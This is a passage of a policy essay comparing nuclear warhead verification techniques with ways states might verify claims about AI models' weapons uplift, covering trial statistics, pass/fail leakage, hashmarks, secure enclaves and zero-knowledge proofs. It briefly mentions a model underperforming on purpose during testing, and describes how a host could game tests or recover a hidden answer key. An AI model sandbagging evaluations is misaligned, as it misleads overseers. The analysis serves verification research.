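The MIT team does not call its method zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees a whole spectrum instead of a flat count. Uranium-238 produces several peaks in that spectrum, and each peak has its own equation. With some simplifying assumptions, an inspector might have enough equations to solve for the warhead's thickness. To prevent this, the host can put plates in front of the warhead without telling the inspector how thick they are, so that the inspector can calculate only the combined thickness of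 the warhead and plates. The experiment did not include these plates, which would have weakened the beam.

Engel and Danagoulian later applied the same idea to slow neutrons in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They used a cylinder that was 90% molybdenum and 10% tungsten to imitate the isotopes in a plutonium core, and a filter of secret composition in place of the foil. Measurements of about five minutes exposed fakes with the wrong mixture. A box built with the right thicknesses to fool the test passed when it faced the beam, but failed when the researchers turned it by 45 or 90 degrees. Explosives stop most neutrons this slow, so the host would first have to take the core out of the warhead. In *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian (2018) simulated but did not build a related design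 that they consider equivalent to a zero-knowledge proof.

### A rotating mask with no secret parts

Sandia's researchers object that the Princeton and MIT methods replace an electronic information barrier with a physical one. In the final report on Sandia's COGNIZANT project, Marleau (2025) points out that the result depends on preloaded detectors or foils that the inspector may not examine. This criticism seems fair. The inspector's random choice protects against mismatched preloads but doesn't reveal what is in a sealed tube. In the MIT method, the inspector can confirm that a foil contains uranium but can't check how the host built it.

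Sandia's alternative has no secret parts. A single detector stands between two warheads, inside a rotating mask that blocks some of their radiation. One half of the mask is the inverse of the other, with solid material directly opposite every hole, so when the mask hides part of the first warhead, it uncovers the matching part of the second.

Call the radiation from a point in the first warhead a, and from the matching point in the second b. At any moment the mask lets through a share m of a and a share 1 − m of b. Adding up all the points gives:

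count = Σ [m × a + (1 − m) × b] = Σ b + Σ m × (a − b)

If the warheads are identical, a − b is zero everywhere, so the count stays flat as the mask turns, apart from random noise. If they differ, the last term rises and falls as the mask turns. The instrument never produces an image of either warhead.

Sandia built a version called CONFIDANTE, which detects fast neutrons, and tested it on plutonium oxide hemispheres at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. COGNIZANT is the gamma-ray version. Its designers wanted a mask under 50 kg and a measurement of no more than an hour, but these aims conflict. A larger detector collects radiation faster, but its count varies slightly as the edge of a hole in the mask moves across it, even when the objects are identical. Random noise hides this variation in a short measurement, but many measurements together could reveal something about the design.

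For inspections, Sandia replaced the computer with a simple counter. The inspectors examine the whole instrument and check it with a neutron source at a distance they choose. The hosts then place one warhead on each side of the instrument and turn the mask to a position, and the inspectors run the counter. An alarm shows the inspectors whether the count was above or below agreed limits, but they don't see the count itself. The hosts turn the mask to a new position and the inspectors repeat the measurement.

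The procedure is easy to follow, but it still hides a number, which the inspector can roughly infer from the agreed limits. The hosts also choose the mask positions, so a dishonest host could avoid the ones most likely to expose a particular fake. Letting the inspector choose the positions at random, as in the Princeton protocol, would help.

In the laboratory, Sandia moved pairs of equally strong sources in circles so that each source looked like a ring. Pairs with equal radii represented matching warheads, and pairs whose radii differed by 2 cm represented mismatches. The results agreed with the team's predictions. These rings were much simpler than a weapon, so the team asked the Pantex plant for more realistic objects.

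Pantex offered five "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which contained the nuclear parts of a weapon design but no explosives or electrical components. In the week of 25 August 2025, the team measured two of them with both instruments. Marleau reports that the data showed a match and a mismatch using fast neutrons, gamma rays typical of plutonium, and higher-energy gamma rays typical of uranium. No published test of the Princeton or MIT method has used objects as similar to a real weapon.

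The final report gives no error rates or measurement times for Pantex and leaves the detailed results to a separate report. Two assemblies can't provide both a matching pair and a mismatched one, so the team probably imitated the matching pair by combining two separate measurements of one object, as it had planned to do if necessary. That is a reasonable test of the physics, but it leaves out the small differences between real warheads of the same type, which could make the count vary even when both are genuine.

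The mask also relies on the radiation a warhead emits on its own. Vavrek and colleagues noted in a 2017 paper that nobody had shown Sandia's approach could reject a neutron source made to resemble a warhead in shape and strength. Measuring several kinds of radiation, as at Pantex, should make such a fake harder to build.

Like the other methods, this one needs a genuine warhead for comparison, but inspectors have some freedom about when to confirm that it is genuine. If they match warhead A with B and B with C, they can later confirm all three by confirming any one of them. Small differences could add up along a long chain, so inspectors would be wise to compare some warheads directly with the reference.

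### A neural network in place of the golden warhead

Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) at the China Institute of Atomic Energy propose replacing the reference, or "golden", warhead with a neural network trained to recognise warheads of many designs. They argue in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* that an inspector can never be sure a golden warhead is genuine, that it may leak secrets, and that it works for only one design.

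A neutron source splits uranium-235 atoms in the object. This releases neutrons that travel through a plastic wall with 400 holes towards 1,024 bubble detectors. The host fills 60% of the holes with plastic rods in a pattern it keeps secret. The rods scatter the neutrons and blur the image of the object. A neural network takes the bubble counts and outputs 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake. The two sides train it together on simulated examples before any inspection.

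So far the scheme has only been simulated. The team used a published, simplified warhead model with 12 kg of highly enriched uranium, along with other designs that it does not disclose. For the fakes, it lowered the enrichment to 49%, removed 4 kg of the uranium or substituted lead. The published detector patterns look different for real and fake objects, and the warhead's round shape is visible only without the wall.

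The paper reports that the network can tell them apart, but it gives no accuracy rate or number of examples and describes no experiment. An earlier paper, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023), does give accuracy figures. Its scheme kept the template and used a network trained to compare two gamma-ray measurements. The network was right in 30 of 32 simulated comparisons (93.8%). A smaller version, which ran on encrypted data so that its operator could not read the measurements, scored 93.4%.

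The Chinese network also accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead. Lyu and colleagues intended this, and present it as evidence that the network doesn't depend on secret details of the design. But doing without the golden warhead has brought back the main weakness of attribute measurement. The network is really testing an attribute, whether there is enough highly enriched uranium, so a host could pass with a box of uranium instead of a warhead.

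The scheme's secrecy is doubtful too. The definition in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* requires any two genuine objects to produce results that the inspector can't tell apart. In the Chinese scheme, the inspector feeds the bubble counts into the network and can presumably read them. The wall hides the object's shape, but the same share of the wall's holes is always filled, so the total count still rises and falls with the amount of uranium-235. Hiding the counts would fix this, but the inspector would then have to trust a sealed computer again.

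## Turning an AI uplift finding into a yes-or-no question

Most warhead instruments give a simple answer that both sides understand. A green mass light on AVNG meant that the object contained more than 2 kg of plutonium. Two states that want a similar light for an AI model first have to agree on what it would mean, and "this model gives little uplift" is too vague. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and different research communities use it for different questions. With wording that vague, a host could run a small study, pick whichever result looked best and truthfully report that it had found little uplift.

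### Three claims and how to check them

The narrowest claim is that a given model, run in an agreed way, scores below a threshold L on a hidden list of questions. An inspector can check this by running the test again, which is fairly easy because the model is a file and the test is a list, provided the equipment keeps both secret. But the claim covers only those questions and doesn't establish what a person could do with the model.

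A host might instead claim that a past trial with human participants found uplift below a threshold. This is closer to what governments want to know, but nobody can repeat the trial during an inspection. The original participants have already practised the task, and a trial with new ones would take weeks. The inspector can check only the records and the analysis.

Good records make that check useful. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 novices. The team registered its main outcome before the work began, and its analysis plan before it knew who was in which group. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using public random numbers from the US standards institute, drawn at times fixed in advance. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. An inspector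 could therefore recompute the group assignments, rerun the analysis and compare it with the registered plan. These steps would not reveal whether a state had invented the measurements.

A second look at the records can also change what a result means. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a review of the same trial's transcripts and notebooks by researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. In the original analysis of one task, 56 people in the model group were recorded as choosing the right materials but only 12 finished, so the main obstacle looked like a lack of manual skill. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people who had a real chance was therefore up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).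 Bad advice from the models explained more of the failures than first thought, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

Nobody could tell from the records whether the others would have succeeded with better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also needed the participants' conversations with the models, and in a weapons test those conversations are hazardous test content. An inspector who is not allowed to read them can check the arithmetic but would probably miss this kind of error.

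Even if a model is clearly capable, the host can claim that the model's safeguards hold. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A high score for Mythos would show what the underlying model can do, but not what a member of the public could get from Fable.

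An inspector can retest safeguards by attacking them. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1% (the usual 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of attempts). But a real attacker chooses methods deliberately, and a new one may work every time. Some safeguards are not software, such as the access controls and protection against theft of the weights listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. An inspector would have to check these through visits and documents. If the inspecting state is worried about the host government itself, safeguards hardly matter, because that government could run the model without them.

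A state with one of the strongest models may have to rely on this claim anyway. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The owner of such a model could not honestly claim that it was below that threshold, but could still claim that it was below a higher one, since Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

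### What carries over from warheads

The score claim is the closest to a warhead measurement. The table matches the parts of the two checks.

| Warhead check | AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, such as 2 kg of plutonium | Line L on test T | Good |
| Unclassified source for testing the instrument | Published model with a known score | Good |
| Information barrier | Sealed computer that releases only pass or fail | Good in principle |
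| Radiation detector | The test and the software that runs it | Partial: the test is secret too |
| Warhead picked from a deployed missile | Model picked from those in use | Partial: the host can switch models in moments |
| Plutonium's gamma-ray lines | Model's answers | **No good match:** answers depend on how testers run the model |
| Green light shows that material is present | Pass shows that an ability is absent | **No good match** |
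| A convincing fake uses up weapons material | A weaker model can stand in for the real one | **No good match:** the fake costs almost nothing |
| Dismantling removes the warhead for good | Deleting the model file | **No good match:** a copy may survive |

A warhead inspection checks that a warhead is present, while an AI uplift test checks that a dangerous capability is absent, and this changes who benefits from a poor measurement. If a detector collects too few gamma rays, a genuine warhead may fail, so an honest host wants a better measurement. If a tester asks an AI model careless questions, the model gets a low score and passes. The inspector therefore has to be sure that the testers tried hard enough, which is separate from the risk that the model underperforms on purpose.

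Under New START, inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. The detectors worked because no one can stop plutonium from emitting neutrons. A model's abilities give off no comparable signal, and testers see only the answers they manage to get, so they can't confirm in the same way that a dangerous ability is absent.

### One model, several scores

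*Elicitation* is the effort put into getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes the wording of the questions, the time and number of attempts allowed, and tools such as web search. Anthropic found that its models' refusals lowered their scores on several biology tests, so for those tests it used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1, not the released one, that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed.

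Small changes to the test software can also change a pass-or-fail result. Anthropic updated its set-up for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, to support newer models' reasoning settings. One model, Opus 5, fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and another, Mythos 5, rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. But if a treaty had set the maximum allowed score at 0.57, Opus 5 would have gone from fail to pass and Mythos 5 from pass to fail, with no change to either model.

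People differ even more than software in what they get out of a model. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants with access to AI models used anywhere from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and 40% of them never uploaded an image for analysis. Heavier users did no better on the one task where the team could test this. The four-hour training course may not have taught participants enough to get good help from the models, so a better-trained group might have shown more uplift.

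The agreed statement therefore has to include the test conditions. It might read: "Version V, without refusal training, with web search and ten attempts at each question, scores below 60 on release 3 of test T." Scher and Thiergart warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that AI testing was still too immature to verify many important properties, even if the security problems were solved. That still seems to be true, since Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes its lower weapons threshold.

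### How testers measure uplift now

Hong and colleagues ran the largest published trial of AI uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 77 novices worked with leading AI models and the internet, and 76 with the internet alone. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for skills a weapon-maker might need, and the models ran without their safety filters. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks, which 5.2% of the model group and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

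The team had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. There were only nine successes in total, too few to learn much about the main outcome. The success rate in the model group was 0.79 times that in the other group, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further in 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

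Suppose two states had agreed to test the claim "uplift below 15 percentage points" on this trial. For the main outcome, the difference was −1.4 points, with an interval of roughly −10 to +7, so the claim holds because the whole interval is below 15. For growing cells, a routine laboratory skill, the success rates were 68.8% and 55.3%. The difference is about 14 points, but the claim fails because the interval runs from about −2 to +29. A host that could choose which outcome to test could therefore determine whether the claim passed.

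The main outcome passes partly because the sequence was hard. When only 6.6% of people succeed without a model, tripling their success rate adds just 13 points. If the states had set the line as a ratio, such as "less than double", the main outcome would have failed, because its interval reaches 2.62. The states also need to agree on which participants to count. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session, but narrowly missed significance among all participants.

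The result also can't be attributed to one model, because participants could switch between models from three companies and two new models became available during the trial. A state that wanted to make a claim about a single version would have to keep that version fixed for all eight weeks.

Trials done entirely on a computer are easier to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes one in which ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered questions over two months and most of the 47 participants with technical training did one longer task.

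*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a yes-or-no rule. In the study, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts wrote plans in response to fictional scenarios about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some used only a search engine, some had an unreleased AI model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

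The rule counts uplift as material if the model raises at least one type of grade by 10% or more of its scale and the increase is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer met the rule's conditions. The choice of statement mattered here too, because experts rated some of the model's instructions as expert-level in all four fields.

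A treaty could likewise write its rule in advance, but this rule puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because its default finding is no material uplift unless the data show otherwise. Each group had only 35 to 49 participants per field, so the study could have missed real uplift. Smaller studies are easier to pass, so a host that wanted to pass would run a small one.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither the company's model, Beam, nor a rival model, Kimi K3, offers material uplift, though it acknowledges that the study was not statistically significant. Novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous biological task using one of the two models. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. If one user in ten scores above zero, the true share of such users could be as high as 45%. The trial also compared the two models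 with each other and not with the internet alone, so it could not measure uplift over ordinary resources.

Anthropic relies on both tests and expert judgement. Specialists who probed Mythos 5.1 rated its uplift on a scale from 0 (no better than textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median was 2. Two chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to 3, while a third gave it 0. With so few experts, replacing one could change the verdict.

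In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without it, so this is only their opinion.

Anthropic does set numerical lines for its automated tests. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a line of 0.80. But the company uses such results as evidence for an overall judgement, so crossing a line doesn't decide the outcome. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next system card, objects that Anthropic does not make clear what higher numbers would have triggered its upper weapons threshold. In that card's exercises, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said their tasks would have been impossible in the time available without the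 model. A rival state would have even more reason to object if it saw only the final verdict.

### How many people it takes to show a small effect

Imagine a larger trial with 100 people in each group, in which 20% succeed with the internet alone and 30% succeed with the model as well. The measured uplift is 10 points. Its standard error is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.061, or 6.1 points

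The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −2 to +22 points, so the host can't confirm that uplift is below 15 points and the inspector can't confirm that there is any. A two-colour light can only show this result as a pass or a fail, and if the purpose is to confirm low uplift, an inconclusive trial should fail.

That rule gives an honest host a reason to run a big trial. The table shows how the interval changes with more participants, and the chance that a trial will confirm "uplift below 15 points" if the true success rates are 20% and 30%.

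| People in each group | 95% interval if the result is 20% and 30% | Chance of confirming the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2 to +22 points | 13% |
| 250 | +2 to +18 | 25% |
| 600 | +5 to +15 | 52% |
| 1,000 | +6 to +14 | 74% |
| 1,600 | +7 to +13 | 91% |

To have a 90% chance of confirming a true claim, the host would need about 3,200 people, roughly twenty times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Few states would pay for a laboratory trial of that size for each new model. Raising the line to 25 points would give the same chance with about 170 people in each group, but the inspector would have to accept a model that might add more than 20 points.

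The two states can use statistics to compare the trade-offs of each threshold, but not to decide which one to choose. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

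Human trials are therefore more useful for choosing line L than for checking each model. If a trial showed that models scoring below 60 on test T gave novices little help, the two states could use the test for routine checks and repeat the trial every few years. This works only while test scores still predict uplift. Hong and colleagues found that strong test scores may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory.

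### What the answers give away

A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both outcomes are equally likely. If p is the chance of a pass as the inspector sees it beforehand, the average is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An inspector who is already 95% sure of a pass gains about 0.29 bits on average from a yes-or-no answer. The host might well accept revealing that much. But repeated answers reveal more if the inspector can change the pass threshold between questions. For example, if a model has scored 63 on a 100-point scale, the inspector can close in on that score by halving the possible range with each question.

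| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Is the score below 50? | No | 50 to 100 |
| Below 75? | Yes | 50 to 75 |
| Below 62.5? | No | 62.5 to 75 |
| Below 68.8? | Yes | 62.5 to 68.8 |
| Below 65.6? | Yes | 62.5 to 65.6 |
| Below 64.1? | Yes | 62.5 to 64.1 |
| Below 63.3? | Yes | 62.5 to 63.3 |

Seven yes-or-no answers are always enough to locate a score on a 100-point scale to within a point, because they can distinguish up to 2⁷, or 128, possibilities.

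Even if the line stays fixed, repeated tests can reveal a model's average score, because its answers can vary from run to run. If its score typically varies by two points either way and it passes 84 runs out of 100, its average is about two points below the line. The equipment should therefore store one answer for each model version and repeat it if anyone asks again.

Repeated runs can expose the test too. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out that a count of correct answers alone lets someone recover the answer key. The host changes one answer and runs the test again. If the count falls, the old answer was right, and if it rises, the new one is. With four options per question, at most two extra runs settle each question, so 401 runs would reveal the key to a 200-question test. A pass-or-fail light leaks the key in a similar way, because the host can look for a set of answers that scores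 exactly at the pass mark and then see which changes switch the light. Each side therefore has its own reason to limit the number of runs.

Reporting results by topic would reveal much more. Ten topics with a light each could produce 1,024 different patterns, and the inspector would learn from a red light which kind of weapon the model could help with. A single average could hide too much, because low scores on nine topics could mask a high score on the tenth. The equipment could instead compare each topic's score with its own threshold internally and show one green light only if all ten scores are below their thresholds. If the model failed, the inspector wouldn't learn which topic was responsible.

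The two states should therefore fix the line, the test conditions and the scoring rule before the first run. Otherwise, the inspector could work out the score by moving the line between runs, or the host could move it to turn a fail into a pass. They should also agree on a yearly quota of runs, much as New START limited visits, and count any repeat after a red light toward that quota. At four runs a year, the inspector could learn at most 20 bits over five years, spread over as many as 20 model versions.

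That limit covers only the lights. Daley warns that a series of such reports may reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments, especially when a rival combines the reports with satellite images, hiring records and other outside information. Testing on fixed dates, whether or not there is a new model, would hide some of this.

A fixed line will also need revising as models and tests change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and the company plans to retire one of its automated biology tests because it doubts the results mean much in practice. A company can make such changes alone, but under a treaty each side would suspect the other of moving the line to suit its own models. The states could revise the test on a set date each year and calibrate the new line on published models. They should apply the new line only to new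 versions, because testing an old model against a second line would narrow the range its score could fall in.

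## Running a hidden test on a hidden model

Once two states have agreed on line L, the test and the model have to be put on one computer to run the test, and whoever controls a computer can normally read everything on it. Engineers have tried three solutions. They can publish the questions and scramble the answer key, so that the owner never has to hand over the model. They can put the test and the model together in a sealed part of a chip. Or they can let the owner run the test alone and then prove the score mathematically.

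### Scrambled answers

The simplest method is the *hashmark*, which Bricman proposed in 2023. It is a question set published with hashed answers. Like the punched template card, a hash fixes each answer without revealing it. The model's owner asks the model a question, hashes the model's answer and compares the result with the published hash. If the two hashes match, the model's answer is right.

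Even the organiser of a hashmark never sees the answers in readable form. Each expert writes questions, hashes the answers, and sends both to the organiser. The organiser passes the questions to the other experts, who answer the ones they can and hash their answers in the same way. To weed out doubtful questions, the organiser keeps only those for which enough experts produced the same hash.

Any difference in spelling changes the hash, so every answer has to be a standard name or code that all experts would write identically. A hashmark can therefore test whether a model knows a fact, but not whether its advice on a practical task would work.

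A good hash can't be reversed, but an attacker can guess an answer, hash the guess and look for a match. For a yes-or-no question, this takes at most two guesses. Bricman therefore uses a deliberately slow hash function, set so that each guess takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. The experts also mix the question into each hash, so an attacker can't prepare one list of hashes for the whole test. The table shows the longest a search could take at that speed.

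| Where the answer must lie | Guesses per question | One question, one core | 200 questions, 1,000 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Four options | 4 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| An AI model's 100 best guesses | 100 | 100 minutes | 20 minutes |
| A list of 10,000 names | 10,000 | 7 days | 33 hours |

A government can easily get a thousand cores, so only answers that aren't on any obvious list would stay secret for long. The third row will probably matter more as models improve. Bricman noted that a model that scores poorly on its first attempts may still produce the right answer within a hundred tries. In a check between states, the host must not learn the answers, but it has both a strong model and plenty of processors.

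Slow hashing does not protect the questions, which the hashmark publishes in plain language because the model has to read them. In a weapons test the questions are hazardous, so publishing them does harm even if nobody recovers an answer. Bricman also worried about drawing attention to the subject, and cited a malicious group that took up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how simple they were to make.

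As one remedy, Bricman considered hiding the sensitive questions among harmless ones. But if only a tenth of the questions are sensitive, a model could answer all of those correctly, get the rest wrong and pass with a score of 10%.

Finally, the owner runs the test alone and can report any score, so the method gives a rival state no evidence, although it protects the model completely and the answers partly. Bricman accepted that it is useful only to people who sincerely want to know what their own model can do.

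### How a chip seals a computation

A *secure enclave* is a part of a chip that keeps data encrypted while the chip is using it, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who don't want the company to see their data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how one works:

- During manufacture, the chip maker burns a secret number into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from it, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
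- Whenever an enclave starts, the chip creates a new key to encrypt the enclave's memory. It destroys this key when the enclave stops.
- As the software loads, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control.
- The chip signs the resulting list of hashes. This signed statement of what is running is an *attestation*.

The user supplies a new number for the chip to include in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. TRIS inspectors would type in a new number at each firmware check for the same reason. The attestation also contains a public key that the enclave has just created. Only that enclave can decrypt what the user encrypts with the key.

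A hash is informative only if the user knows which software produces it. The best solution is to publish the source code and build it by a fixed recipe, so that any outsider can rebuild the software and get the same hash. This doesn't work for the lowest layers, such as the processor's built-in instructions, because chip makers keep that code secret, so users have to trust what the makers say about it.

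All this protects one customer from the machine's operator, but an uplift test has two customers, the model's owner and the tester, who also distrust each other. If both can read the whole program first, they can check the attestation, upload their secrets and trust the program to release only the agreed answer. However, the owner's code for running the model may contain trade secrets, and the tester's grading code may be hazardous test content. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

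*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes another protection for the host. The agreed program can let the hidden test send queries to the model but not read its weights, and can limit the test's output to a pass or fail. A malicious test would then have almost no way to leak the model.

### Google's model and a private question set

Trask and colleagues reported the first evaluation in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model whose weights it has never published. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. No model had ever processed them, and they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, among other subjects. AVERI, a nonprofit institute that studies how to verify claims about AI, was the evaluator. Singapore's AI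 safety institute ran a second evaluation of the same model with its own private questions.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. The model's owner provides a mock version of the model that takes the same kind of input. The evaluator uses it to write and debug the test.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each party asks the enclave for an attestation and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.
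4. The owner uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both encrypted. Each also uploads its code.
5. Each party reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out sections. The enclave runs only what both have approved.
6. The model answers the questions. The enclave releases the total scores and shuts down.

The last step went differently in practice. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and its staff graded them, so it saw much more than totals. This was reasonable for a safety test in which Google's main concern was its weights. In a weapons test between states, the inspector's staff would be reading answers to weapons questions from a rival's model. If the model were dangerous, the host would be giving the inspector the help that the test was meant to detect. Releasing only a total would require grading the answers inside the enclave, with an answer key or a second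 AI model as the grader.

Trask and colleagues disclose the other shortcuts. Gemini relies on some of Google's own software components, and replacing them with public ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that it all stayed within the approved list, and knowingly accepted this limitation. The enclave's operating system is open source, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because the build process includes private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report.

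Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. Trask and colleagues say an enclave is safe as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker do not work together against the user. That gives an ordinary customer some reassurance, but AVERI needed to protect its secret from Google itself. In a warhead inspection, the equivalent would be the host keeping the instrument in its own building and certifying that it worked properly.

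The arrangement was suited to keeping private questions from leaking into the training of future models. Google had little reason to attack its own enclave for a few test questions and would have risked its reputation by doing so. A state that wanted to hide a dangerous model from a rival would have much stronger reasons to attack the enclave.

The model was also small enough to fit on a single NVIDIA H100, a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues list enclaves that span many machines as future work. They cite an NVIDIA figure that the sealed hardware slows the work by less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort.

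In an earlier pilot in 2024, OpenMined, whose software both projects used, worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. They tested GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, on five rows from a set of biology questions. The pilot showed that the parts of the system worked together, but neither side had a valuable secret at stake.

### What a sealed test costs

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype built at the University of Cambridge. Its enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off space that stops either side's code from interfering with the rest, and outputs a single combined result. It then signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. Anyone can later look up a model's result on a test without seeing the model or the test.

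The team used Amazon's enclaves, which at the time ran only on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips (GPUs) that normally run AI models. To fit Llama 3.1, a published model with 8 billion parameters, into the enclave, the team compressed it to 4 bits per parameter. The team then gave the model 500 questions from each of three public tests, running it in the enclave, outside the enclave on the same kind of processor, and uncompressed on a GPU.

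| Measure | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave costs about 48 times as much as a GPU. The ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary is for an ordinary processor without the enclave. Nearly all of the enclave's extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, since sealing the computation only roughly doubled the cost. At 1.84 tokens a second, the enclave would need 15 hours to produce 100,000 tokens, which the GPU could produce in about eight minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on GPUs to cut the extra cost to as little as five times. Even at the prototype's prices, a test that produced a million tokens would cost $58, a negligible amount for a government.

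A more serious problem is that the compressed model scored 7.5 points lower than the full one. A low score is a pass, so if line L had been 55%, the full model would have failed and its compressed copy would have passed. Any compression that the hardware requires therefore favours the host. The prototype can sign a statement that a compressed model came from a particular original, but this doesn't establish that the copy is equally capable, so the two states would have to test the full model or lower the line to compensate.

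Both prototypes also used fixed lists of questions. Scher and Thiergart note that a thorough evaluation may need to retrain the model or examine its internal workings, and that specifying in advance what code an evaluator may run for this would be complicated. An expert who probes the model for days would have the same difficulty, because each new question depends on the last answer, which the enclave is supposed to keep inside.

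### Proving the score instead of sealing the machine

A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The host commits to its model by publishing a hash or a similar short value, runs the test on its own computers and produces a file that proves the committed model gave certain answers. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the statement to be proved as:

y = F(W, x, r)

W stands for the weights, x for the question and r for a random number that the host did not choose. F is the exact calculation that turns these into the answer y. To prove a test score, the host would extend the calculation to compare each answer with the key and show that the total is below L.

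The proof works much like Alice's buckets of marbles. The host commits to all the intermediate results of the calculation before it knows which random checks will be used. A false step anywhere would almost certainly cause one of the checks to fail. In Sable, Solberg's system, the chance that a false proof passes a round of checks is about 1 in 10³¹. Anyone can verify the proof later without the weights.

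Until recently, these proofs took far too long. According to Solberg, an earlier system, zkLLM, could take up to about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model. *zkComposer* (2026) says that waiting for a proof would severely degrade any such service for its users. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review of ways to govern AI models in use, concluded that the method still needed research and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered it.

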